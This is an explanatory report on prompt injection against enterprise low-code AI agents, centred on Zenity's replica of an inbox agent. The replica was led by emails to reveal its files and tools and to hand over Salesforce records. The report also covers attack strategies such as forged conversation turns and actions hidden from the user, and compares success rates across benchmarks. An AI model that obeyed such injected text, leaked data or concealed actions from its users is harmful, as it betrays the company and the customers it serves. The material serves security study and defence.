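# Prompt injection and tool misuse in enterprise AI agents that act without human approval

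## What a low-code agent is made of and what sets it running

A low-code agent is an AI agent that an employee assembles from plain-language instructions and ready-made connectors, with little or no programming. Companies build these agents on platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce and ServiceNow. The agents sort incoming mail, answer customers and look up business records, and some send replies or change records without anyone checking first. Their central security problem is prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions in text it was only meant to process. This can lead to tool misuse, where the agent uses a permitted tool for a purpose its owner did not intend. The damage depends heavily on how the agent is built and what starts it.

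### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, based on patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. By itself, it can draft a reply to a customer but cannot send it, and it has no information about that customer beyond what its input contains.

An agent is a language model with software around it that turns some of the model's output into actions. When the model writes the name of a function and its input values, the software runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* calls a model an agent only once it also has an identity to log in with, instructions, tools and business knowledge, so asking a model a question and reading the reply does not count as using an agent.

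A low-code platform supplies all the surrounding software. Microsoft (2024) advertised Copilot Studio as having "thousands of prebuilt connectors", which are ready-made links to other programs such as Outlook or Salesforce. The employee who builds and configures the agent, called the maker, picks connectors from a list and describes the job in ordinary English. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* stresses that any employee can do this, even one who isn't a trained developer. So the person who decides what the agent can reach may never have had to think about hostile input, which programmers routinely worry about when they connect a public web form to a customer database.

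It is hard to say how many such agents are in use, because the available figures come from vendors and cover more than low-code agents. Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the number of agents in Agent 365, the company's product for controlling and securing agents, at over 50 million in October 2026, up 30% in a quarter. That total includes agents that are not low-code. Salesforce (2026) reported 7.2 billion "Agentic Work Units" for the quarter that ended on October 31, 2026, but the unit is Salesforce's own, and the count includes two newly added agent products, Fin and Qualified. Use is clearly large and growing, but neither figure shows how many agents act without approval.

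### McKinsey's agent and Zenity's replica

At an event in London on October 21, 2024, Microsoft announced agents that could start by themselves (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft brings autonomous agents to Dynamics 365 and Copilot Studio*, 2024). One of its showcase customers was the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, which had a pilot agent for taking on new clients. The agent identified the right experts and helped to staff teams. Microsoft claimed it could cut lead time by 90% and administrative work by 30%, but did not explain how it arrived at either number.

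A Microsoft video from late October 2024 showed the agent at work. According to Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, the agent runs unattended. It monitors an inbox for customer requests, reviews each customer's earlier engagements, selects a suitable consultant, and emails that consultant the request and the background. Zenity, which sells security and governance for AI agents, calls it a customer service agent.

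Zenity then built a simplified copy of McKinsey's agent in Copilot Studio. The replica also watches an open inbox, and any new email triggers it. It can search one file, which lists the customer support representative responsible for each account. The second part of Zenity's *AgentFlayer* gives the file's name as "Customer Support Account Owners.csv" and its size as about ten rows. The replica can also send email and fetch records from Salesforce, a customer relationship management (CRM) system that stores a company's customers, contacts and deals. Salesforce stands in for the various databases behind McKinsey's agent. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, reported that Zenity had connected the replica to a Salesforce sandbox, a test environment, so the records it later disclosed in response to Zenity's emails belonged to no real customer.

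Zenity claims that its replica has the same mechanics and tools as McKinsey's agent, and it states that McKinsey let any email trigger the original. But it cites only the promotional video for how McKinsey configured the agent, and Microsoft's written announcement contains nothing about which senders could start it. The replica is good evidence about a design that Microsoft held up as a model and about how Copilot Studio handled that design in early 2025, but much weaker evidence about McKinsey's own system, which may have had filters that the video left out.

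### The parts

The maker writes instructions that describe the model's job and how to do it. In the replica, the instructions are roughly to route each customer request to the right representative. The model receives them on every run, along with that run's other input.

A knowledge source is a file, site or database that the agent can search when it composes an answer. Microsoft treats this layer as read-only, meaning that it supplies facts and changes nothing. BeyondTrust lists Salesforce, ServiceNow, cloud databases and public websites among the sources a maker can attach. The maker chooses the source but, in Copilot Studio at least, cannot make the agent use a specific article from it on demand. The model picks what looks relevant to the query.

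A tool is a function, with defined inputs and outputs, that the agent can call to read or change something outside itself. The replica's email tool needs a recipient, a subject and a body, and the Salesforce tool needs an input specifying which records to fetch. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* advises makers that they can set an input's value themselves if it is the same every time. If they don't, the agent fills it in during the run from the text it has at that moment, so it can end up choosing who receives an email.

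The orchestrator is the planning layer, which uses a language model to decide which tools to call or sources to search, and in what order. Older chatbots had no orchestrator, so the maker scripted every branch of a conversation by hand in units that Microsoft calls topics. The orchestrator can still include topics in a plan as ready-made dialogues. According to Microsoft, it plans using the name, description, inputs and outputs of everything available to it. In a chat, it also uses the last ten turns of the conversation. When an event starts the run, it uses the data about the event, any instructions attached to the trigger, and the agent's general instructions. The orchestrator then produces an ordered list of steps, and the platform executes them.

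Microsoft tells makers that a tool's name matters more than anything else in the orchestrator's choice of tool, and that for a translation request the orchestrator will more readily pick a tool called "TranslateText" than one called "Flow1". In the replica, an email about an invoice leads to a Salesforce lookup because the model chooses that step based on the email, the instructions and the tool's name, not because a line of code requires it. Makers are paying for this flexibility, since they no longer have to foresee every kind of request. It also gives whoever writes the incoming text some influence over the plan. Microsoft's Defender security researchers call an agent's capabilities "effectively equivalent to code execution", within the limits of the tools it has.

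The last part is the trigger, an event that starts the agent without anyone asking it to run. The event might be an arriving email, a new file in a shared folder, a completed task or the passing of an hour. The trigger puts information about the event into a message, which Microsoft calls the payload, and sends it to the agent through a connector. The maker can also write instructions into the payload, so an email trigger can send the model the maker's instructions and a stranger's words in the same message. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* explains that during testing the maker must manually choose an event and send it to the agent. Once the maker publishes the agent, it responds to each event automatically, and the Activity page keeps a step-by-step record that may go unread.

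### Who is present when the agent runs

The same parts can serve three quite different situations, and the risk is not the same in each.

In an employee chat, a member of staff types a request and reads the answer. Microsoft's Defender researchers give the example of an agent that fetches internal documents, summarises them and sends the action items to the people concerned. It opens the documents under the identity of the signed-in employee. The employee has a stake in the company and sees the reply, but may see little of what the agent read or did to produce it. A colleague or an outsider may have written the document being summarised.

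In a public chat, the person typing is an outsider. The same researchers describe a support chatbot on a company's website that requires no login and has customer information in its knowledge base. A user is present here too, but that user could be the attacker, so asking them to confirm an action protects at most the user.

A run started by an event involves no conversation. The Defender researchers' example is a finance agent that processes every message to an invoice mailbox, writes payment details into the CRM and emails a confirmation to the sender. Neither the outsider who wrote the email nor any employee is present during the run. McKinsey's agent and Zenity's replica also run this way.

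For security, it is more useful to call an agent autonomous in a given action if the action takes effect without a person approving it first. Vendors tend to define autonomy by how a run begins. Microsoft, for example, describes autonomous agents as taking action without waiting for a user's prompt. Under the approval-based definition, an agent in an employee chat is autonomous when it updates a record as soon as it decides to, even though the employee is sitting there. An agent started by an event is not autonomous in sending email if its drafts wait in a queue until a clerk releases them.

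In practice, an agent can meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other. Microsoft's 2024 announcement listed among its autonomous agents one at Pets at Home, a British pet care chain, that compiles cases of possible profit loss "for skilled human review". The agent gathers the material and people decide what to do about it. Whether an agent is autonomous in sending email depends on whether a person must approve each message, not on how capable its model is.

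### Whose authority the agent uses

Salesforce restricts which programs can access its records, so an agent must make every call under some account, which may be the current user's. Salesforce's Agentforce agents for employees log in as the person they are helping and follow that person's permissions, so a manager can get things from them that a junior colleague cannot.

An agent may use its maker's credentials instead of the user's. Copilot Studio lets makers store their own connection to a service in the agent, and everyone who uses the agent then works through that connection. BeyondTrust describes a bot in the chat program Slack that answers questions about tickets in Jira, a system for tracking work. If the bot runs on its maker's Jira login and the maker opens it to all of Slack, guest subcontractors can read tickets that they couldn't open themselves. According to Microsoft, the platform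 allows both maker and user credentials by default, but administrators can forbid maker credentials.

The third possibility is an account that belongs to the agent. Microsoft says that in Foundry, another of its platforms for building agents, an agent running without a user acts under its own authority and can reach whatever an administrator has assigned to its account. New Copilot Studio agents also get such an identity if the feature is on, according to Microsoft. But Microsoft still lists the maker's credentials as the only option for event triggers, and any tool that needs a login during an autonomous run must use them too. An administrator who forbids maker credentials therefore breaks every agent that works in the background, because each call would need a person to sign in. So when a stranger's email starts a Copilot Studio agent, the agent uses its absent maker's access to act for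 someone who may have no account with the company.

### One customer request, step by step

Suppose that a buyer at an existing client writes to the replica's inbox. Her last invoice lists forty licences instead of fourteen, and she would like someone to correct it. The orchestrator composes its plan afresh each time, so the order can vary, but a normal run goes about like this:

1. The email arrives and the trigger fires. The platform packs the message into a payload, adds any instructions the maker attached to the trigger, and passes it to the agent.
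2. The orchestrator takes in the payload, the agent's instructions, and the names and descriptions of the file and the two tools. From these it makes a plan: identify the account, find its owner, collect the background, notify the owner.
3. The agent searches the account-owners file for the buyer's company and gets back the name of the representative.
4. It calls the Salesforce tool, through the maker's stored connection, and receives the company's record and earlier requests as text.
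5. The model writes a short summary of the complaint and the history. The agent calls the email tool with the representative's address as the recipient, and the message goes out.
6. The representative opens the email and starts on the invoice.

She is the first employee to see any part of the run, and by then the agent has already read the customer's record and forwarded part of it. The buyer was a real customer with a real complaint, but anyone who knew the address could have triggered the agent.

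## Prompt injection and why agents obey it

Prompt injection occurs when a language model receives text as content to process but obeys it as an instruction. Suppose the next email to the replica's inbox comes from a stranger with no invoice to dispute. Part of the message reads like a customer's request, and part tells the agent to look something up and send the answer to the stranger's own address. If the agent does this, it has obeyed an instruction from the email that its maker never gave.

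The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the problem clearly in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the agency published on 8 December 2025. His example is a recruiter's system that scores job applications. The developer instructs the model to judge whether a CV meets the requirements, and the software then adds the CV to the prompt. A candidate with no access to the system may get an interview by hiding an instruction in the CV to approve it.

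### One sequence of tokens

Software converts all of a language model's input into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the model does not receive separate documents. In the replica, that sequence contains everything the orchestrator plans from, including the stranger's email and each search result or Salesforce record that comes back during the run.

The model calculates which token is likely to come next, given everything before it, and repeats this until the output is complete. This calculation produces the agent's plan, its choice of tool and the recipient's address. According to David C, a model has no "data" or "instructions" inside it, only a next token. Any part of the sequence can influence the result, and nothing in the model checks whether the person who wrote that part had the authority to direct the agent. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains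 a fundamental security challenge for AI* finds that models on remote servers and models on a user's own device have the same weakness, because both mix instructions and content in one context.

Developers try to label each part of the input by who wrote it, and they train models to give the developer's instructions priority over anything that looks like an instruction in an email or a web page. This helps a good deal, but the labels are tokens like the rest of the input, and the priority is a learned tendency that can fail on input unlike the training examples.

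Attackers take advantage of this by making their text look as if it came from a more authoritative source. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, sorted the attacks from a public competition into 27 strategies. Text that imitated the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. When they reran some of the successful attacks on a range of models, fake formatting marks and invented conversation turns were among the three best strategies, with success rates of around 30%. These forgeries would not work if models could reliably identify where a piece of text came from.

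Agents also obey because their job requires them to act on some of the requests they receive by email. The buyer with the wrong invoice wrote a request in ordinary English, and the replica was right to act on it. A model that ignored every request in an email would be immune to this attack but couldn't do the job. The model therefore has to separate the requests it should serve from the ones it shouldn't, using only the wording of the email and a few lines written by the maker.

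### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers have dealt with a similar-looking problem. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a program builds a query by inserting a visitor's input directly into the SQL, a visitor who types SQL into a surname field can get the database to run it. In a bad case, an attacker can read or alter the whole database this way.

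The remedy is the parameterised query. The programmer writes the query with blanks in it, and the program sends the visitor's text separately, as values to fill them. Those values can't change the structure of the query, so the database never runs them as commands.

A prompt has no separate slots for data. A developer can introduce a customer's message as data and put it in quotation marks, but the model processes the label, the punctuation and the message together. David C describes the usual defences, such as detecting injections or marking content as data, as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection, and he wants organisations to manage it as a risk that remains after every precaution.

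Unlike a surname typed into a search form, which should never change the query, a customer's email can legitimately change an agent's plan, because the agent's job is to work out what the customer wants. Even if the agent could perfectly separate instructions from data, its designers would still have to decide how much the email should be allowed to change the plan. Some architectures limit this from outside the model.

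David C argues from how models work and reports no experiment. His conclusion is about guarantees, so large improvements in practice would not contradict it. A developer can show that injected text won't run in a parameterised query, but can only measure how often a language model follows it.

### Jailbreaks, confused deputies and misconfigured agents

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as advice on making a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of that model, treats jailbreaks and prompt injection separately, although OpenAI uses the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to test for both. The techniques overlap, but the harms differ. An injected instruction can request an ordinary action that is wrong only because of who requested it and who receives the result. The replica fetches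 customer records and sends emails all day, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests would not obviously make it refuse one more lookup and one more email.

Prompt injection resembles the confused deputy problem, in which a program with extensive access is tricked into using it for someone with less. An agent that processes a stranger's email with its absent maker's credentials is in this position. The confused deputy problem is broader, since attackers have long tricked ordinary programs in the same way, and injected text is one means of doing it. David C recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that developers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

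He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. So a model that reads email from strangers should have no access to privileged tools. The replica could not do its job under this rule, because even the honest buyer's complaint leads to a Salesforce lookup that the buyer could not perform herself.

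A misconfigured agent can do harm without anyone tricking it. When BeyondTrust's Slack bot shows Jira tickets to a subcontractor, it does what its maker set it up to do, and the maker can fix the problem by changing the login. Prompt injection can still work on an agent with carefully chosen permissions, although the attacker will get less out of it.

Some exploits of AI agents fit none of these categories. Willison (2026) corrected one of his own posts in August after a reader objected that the attack it described was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed a malicious instruction. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's environment produces the exploit. If "prompt injection" covered every security failure involving a language model, the term would be of little help in choosing a remedy.

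### When the attacker's email is the task

Researchers usually divide prompt injection into two kinds, a division that Dziemian and colleagues trace to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023). In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the user is innocent, and the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read for the user, such as a web page or a shared document.

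This works well for an employee chat, where a document may turn the agent against the person who asked for a summary, and for a public chat, where the person typing may be the attacker. It works badly for an inbox agent, where a stranger's email starts the run and sets the task. That makes the stranger something like a user trying to override the maker, but the email also arrives through a connector as data from outside the company, which looks like an indirect attack. OpenAI defines an indirect attack as content that redirects an agent "beyond the user's request". In this case there is no user's request to go beyond, so the only standard left is the maker's general instructions.

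The classification matters in practice because developers train and test against direct and indirect injection separately, with different results. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, which means about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with about 1 in 500 indirect ones. An inbox agent might match the better figure if the model holds firmly to the maker's instructions against anyone who writes in. It might also do worse than either figure. Developers teach models to distrust instructions in retrieved material, but a model may treat an email as a user's request if the platform passes it in as the opening message of the run. In each scenario that Dziemian and colleagues designed, a benign user set the task and the attacker controlled only part of the material, so their results don't show what happens when the attacker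 writes the whole request.

### The customer who asks politely

An agent can also obey an email that contains no trick. For example, a customer writes that she is planning next year's budget and politely asks for the contract values and renewal dates of the other firms her representative handles. The agent looks them up and sends them.

Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in the results an agent gets from its tools. This customer hid nothing and may mean no harm, so her email doesn't meet that definition. Another test is whether the model obeyed something it had received as content to process. Under that test, her tone and intentions don't matter, and the answer depends on the job the agent's maker gave it. The replica's instructions are to route each request to the right representative. It treated her email as an order instead of a request to pass on, so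 by this test the case is prompt injection, though an innocent instance.

If the same email went to a support agent whose maker told it to answer customers' questions from the CRM, the failure would be a misconfiguration instead. The agent would be doing what its maker delegated to it, for a person it was told to serve, but nothing would limit which records each customer may see.

This makes a security term depend on a few lines of English that the maker wrote in a hurry, and those lines are often too vague to settle the question. "Handle customer requests" could support either reading. But the company loses the same data in both cases, and a filter that searches for suspicious wording would find nothing in either. David C already distrusts filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways. A polite question may not contain any attack-like phrase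 at all.

### How often injections succeed

The largest samples come from two public competitions in which contestants attacked agents for prize money. Both took place on a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the competition of March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Any breach of the agent's policy counted as a success, including leaking private data, misusing a tool and producing forbidden text. Even a polite request would have counted if it worked. The average success rate was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. For indirect attacks that aimed at a forbidden action, it was 36.8%.

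The organisers then picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single query caused a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten queries caused one in close to 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the result indicates what an attacker who has a stock of proven attacks could do. An attacker without one would need more tries. The models date from early 2025 or before, and their developers have since replaced them.

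In the three-week competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Over many attempts, contestants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so there was little sign that contestants were running out of attacks.

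Success was harder to achieve here than in 2025. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out a specific harmful action and also hide it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, and its reply passed the check in roughly half of those cases, for a success rate of 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant to an agent that runs with no user present, because nobody reads the reply.

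Developers publish their own measurements with each major model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, all intended to cause irreversible harm such as data theft or an unauthorised payment. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within fifteen. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the chances were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested competitors' models in their publicly available form, which may have included such safeguards.

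Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attacks that adapt to the model. In coding tasks, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. In a web browser, professional testers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. They succeeded in 3.7% of attempts, and those successes came from 11 scenarios. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no browser attack succeeded.

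The Decoder reported that last result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But the zero is for the model combined with filters that Anthropic runs in its own products. A maker who picks the same model on another company's platform does not necessarily get those filters, and results from 129 browser scenarios are weak evidence of how an agent would handle prompt injection in an email inbox.

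In OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, indirect attacks from GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, redirected the agent in 0.21% of attempts, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company built the attacker partly because its latest models scored too near the maximum on common robustness tests for the results to be informative. But OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so they may resist its attacks better than unfamiliar ones. Gray Swan's test of Astra suggests that they do. Of 1,810 attacks devised by human contestants, 8.5% succeeded at least once in fifteen attempts.

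In 2025, SecurityWeek reported that an automated attack in an email scenario succeeded in 99.8% of cases against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. The method tests attack texts, discards the failures and keeps refining the rest. Google's current models do far better in outside tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives figures from a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in late 2026. Within fifteen attacks, content planted by an attacker compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%.

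At the other end of the same tracker, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), failed 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a 64.7% failure rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. So the same kind of attack can rarely succeed against one model and almost always succeed against another. A model's general ability is a poor guide to its resistance. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link, not statistically significant, between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to injection. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

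### Why the rates cannot be compared

Comparing these numbers does not give a valid trend or ranking. The results for three models that went through several tests show why. One of the tests is an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in late 2025.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate | Source |
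|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition, every attempt | 1 | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Selected successful attacks from that competition | 1 | 2.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 1 | 3.77% | OpenAI |
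| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Browser, no safeguards | 1 | 29.7% | Anthropic |

Much of the variation in attack success rates comes from the choice of attacks. Competition results include every attempt, even weak first tries, while some benchmarks use only attacks that have already worked. That difference alone raises the rate for Opus 4.5 from 0.5% to 2.5%, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 8.5% to 45%.

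The setting can change which model resists prompt injection better, as well as how often attacks succeed. On Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks, Mythos 5 did better than the related model Claude Sonnet 5, against which attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time within fifteen attempts. In the browser test without safeguards, 0.93% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that results for Claude Opus 4.6 also varied by setting. All 200 attempts failed in a coding environment, but in a graphical interface a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

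Reported success rates also depend on what counts as a success. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, scores an attack as successful only if the agent completes both the attacker's task and the user's own task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a competition that used AgentDojo's scenarios and judged contestants by that rule, but the paper's main results count the attacker's task alone, which is easier to achieve. The choice of denominator also changes the rate. The 2025 competition's average success rate over direct and indirect attacks is 12.7% when its organisers divide by user sessions, but about 3.4% when the 62,000 successes are divided by the 1.8 million attempts.

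A large collection of attacks can also lack variety. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported research suggesting that a larger set may be the same attack repeated many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but not near copies. One contestant submitted 63 almost identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, all using a template that told the model it was inside a simulation.

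None of these tests used a low-code agent like the replica. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is closer in subject, as it uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor, a security vendor, claims successful attacks on the leading models of every provider. It also claims that its benchmark is the only known one with a success against Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5%. A success rate in a test environment is not the probability of a breach at a company, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out about OpenAI's figures.

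The tests also differ greatly from an actual inbox in what the attacker knows. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which the attacker must extract sensitive information from a conversation without any knowledge of it. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, contestants saw the whole conversation up to the attack and knew which tool call they had to cause. The researchers therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for a single exchange. A stranger who writes to a company's agent starts without this knowledge and would first have to find out what the agent can reach and what its tools are called.

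## Getting an agent to name its knowledge sources and tools

Discovery is the stage of an attack in which the attacker learns what information an agent has and what it can do. With a public inbox, the attacker must first find out whether an agent handles the messages at all. A support address may lead to a clerk, a program that sends everyone the same acknowledgement, or a language model with access to the CRM.

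An attacker targeting an agent wants to know what triggers it, which knowledge sources it can search, which tools it can call and with what inputs, and what instructions its maker wrote. In a public chat, the attacker can ask about all of this and read the answers on screen. When an email triggers the agent, there is no chat window to show the answers, so the attacker has to get the agent to misuse its email tool to send them out, without knowing beforehand whether it has one.

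### Zenity's two emails

Sharbat's *A Copilot Studio Story* (2025), written for Zenity, describes the test, which began with the knowledge sources because Zenity had built the replica and knew its address. In the first email, Zenity told the agent to send the names of its knowledge sources to an outside address instead of routing a customer's request. The agent did so, and its reply named the account-owners file.

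The second email was almost the same, except that it asked for tools. The reply listed the two tools that Zenity had connected, "Send-an-email-V2" and "Get-records". It also listed internal Copilot Studio tools that Zenity had not added, including UniversalSearchTool, which agents on the platform use to search their knowledge sources.

Zenity calls the first step "very easy" but gives no count of failed attempts, so the test shows that discovery was possible but not how often it would work. Zenity also sells protection for Copilot Studio agents. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports but calls Zenity's account of the full attack "sobering reading". Microsoft's response is better evidence than either source. Zenity reported the problem on February 21, 2025, and Microsoft confirmed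 the behaviour on March 13 and issued a fix on April 24.

Zenity's exact emails stopped working after the fix. Models have become much harder to redirect since then, but the attack success rates in public competitions and system cards mostly cover plainly harmful actions, such as leaking private data or making an unauthorised payment. A request for a list of tools looks harmless, so a model that reliably refuses to send out customer records might still answer it.

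### How MITRE classifies the steps

*ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, includes Zenity's test as a 14-step case study and lists four of the steps under discovery.

| What the attacker learns | How the attacker learns it | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| An incoming email starts the agent | Infers it from receiving a reply | Activation Triggers |
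| The agent can send email | Infers it from the same reply | Tool Definitions |
| The agent can search the account-owners file | The agent names the file | Embedded Knowledge |
| The agent can fetch Salesforce records | The agent names the tool | Tool Definitions |

A single reply to an address the attacker chose is enough for the first two rows, whatever the reply contains, and it also confirms that there is an agent.

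The techniques in the table belong to a broader one, which MITRE calls *Discover AI Agent Configuration*. An attacker can get into the configuration files or dashboards directly, or ask the agent what tools it has. ATLAS puts stealing an agent's instructions under a separate technique, Discover LLM System Information. Neither of Zenity's two emails asked for the instructions.

The ATLAS case study differs from Zenity's account in its opening steps. In ATLAS, the researchers look for support addresses on the target organisation's website, then send probing emails and check the automatic replies for signs of an agent. Zenity's posts describe no such search. They start from the assumption that an attacker has found the inbox, which is reasonable when the target is one's own replica. The ATLAS steps are a plausible way for a real attacker to begin, but they are not evidence that anyone has identified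 an unknown company's agent this way.

ATLAS labels the case an exercise, not an incident. Its July 2026 version rates every technique in the table "Demonstrated", a level below "Realized", the rating for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents.

### Why the model could answer

A model can't choose a tool it has no information about, so the platform puts a definition of each tool into the model's input. Each definition gives the tool's name, what it does and the inputs it needs. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in *How to calculate the tokens when using function call*, a 2023 thread on the company's developer forum, OpenAI inserts the definitions into the system message, the part of the input that carries the developer's instructions, and charges for them as input tokens.

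Copilot Studio's orchestrator plans from the same kind of text, and it also receives the names and descriptions of knowledge sources. The model could therefore list the replica's tools as easily as it could summarise any other part of its input, without anyone breaking into a configuration page. It could presumably have listed each tool's inputs too, since it needs those to make a call.

This also explains the internal search tool. The replica needed a way to search its file, so the platform supplied a tool but didn't show it to the maker among the agent's connected tools. In its entry on malicious tools, MITRE warns of a similar gap, in which an agent may receive a fuller version of a tool's definition than the user interface shows. A maker who checks the configuration screen may therefore not see everything the model can describe.

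An instruction never to reveal the model's configuration is only more text in the same sequence, so a later email can compete with it. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that such instructions make a model evasive with honest users and don't stop a determined attacker. The blog presents this as practical experience and reports no measurements, but it fits with how models process instructions.

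An attacker can't fully trust the agent's answer, because language models sometimes invent plausible names. Zenity could check the reply against the agent it had configured, but an outsider would have to try using a name and look at the result.

### What the names are worth

Once the replica's first reply had named a file, an attacker could ask for that file's contents rather than for whatever information the replica had. Zenity asked for the contents of "Customer Support Account Owners.csv" once it also had the tool list. The file name also indicates that the company assigns a named representative to each account and keeps the assignments in a spreadsheet. MITRE's *Embedded Knowledge* describes this as a way to understand the agent's role and identify valuable targets.

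Tool names reveal what an agent can access and do. MITRE's *Tool Definitions* gives the example of a tool that reveals access to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage and sharing services. "Get-records" indicates a database, and anyone who knows the Salesforce connector may recognise the name. "Send-an-email-V2" shows that the agent can email information out of the company. An agent with only one of these tools would be a much less attractive target, so a tool list also helps an attacker decide which agents to attack.

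The system prompt, which is the set of instructions a developer gives a model, can also help an attacker because it may contain the rules the attacker has to get around. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose system prompt mentions a limit of $5,000 in transactions per day. Learning the limit gains the attacker very little if the bank's payment software enforces it, but if only the model does, the attacker now knows which rule to talk the model out of.

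### Whether a leaked configuration is a breach

Zenity considers the two replies a serious leak on their own and calls their contents "sensitive internal details". Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical and paid Zenity an $8,000 bounty. That rating doesn't show whether Microsoft considered the leak of names serious by itself, because Zenity's findings also included the theft of customer records, and Microsoft did not publish a separate rating for the names.

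OWASP takes nearly the opposite view of system prompts, arguing that developers should never treat them as secret or rely on them as a security control. It is a mistake to put a password in the prompt, or to include rules about which user may see which records and leave that decision to a language model. Hiding the prompt corrects neither mistake, and attackers can work out most of the rules anyway by trying things and watching how the model responds.

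OWASP's argument about instructions also applies to tool names. If a stranger who knows the name "Get-records" can use it to obtain the records, the flaw is that a stranger's email can direct that tool at all. The developers of OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that people run on their own computers, seem to take a similar view. *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of OpenClaw's threat model, lists the risk that an attacker will learn the assistant's tools by asking, reports no specific defence against it, and rates the remaining risk as low. But OpenClaw's code is public, so its standard tools were never secret, and a company has more to lose if its private agent reveals its tools.

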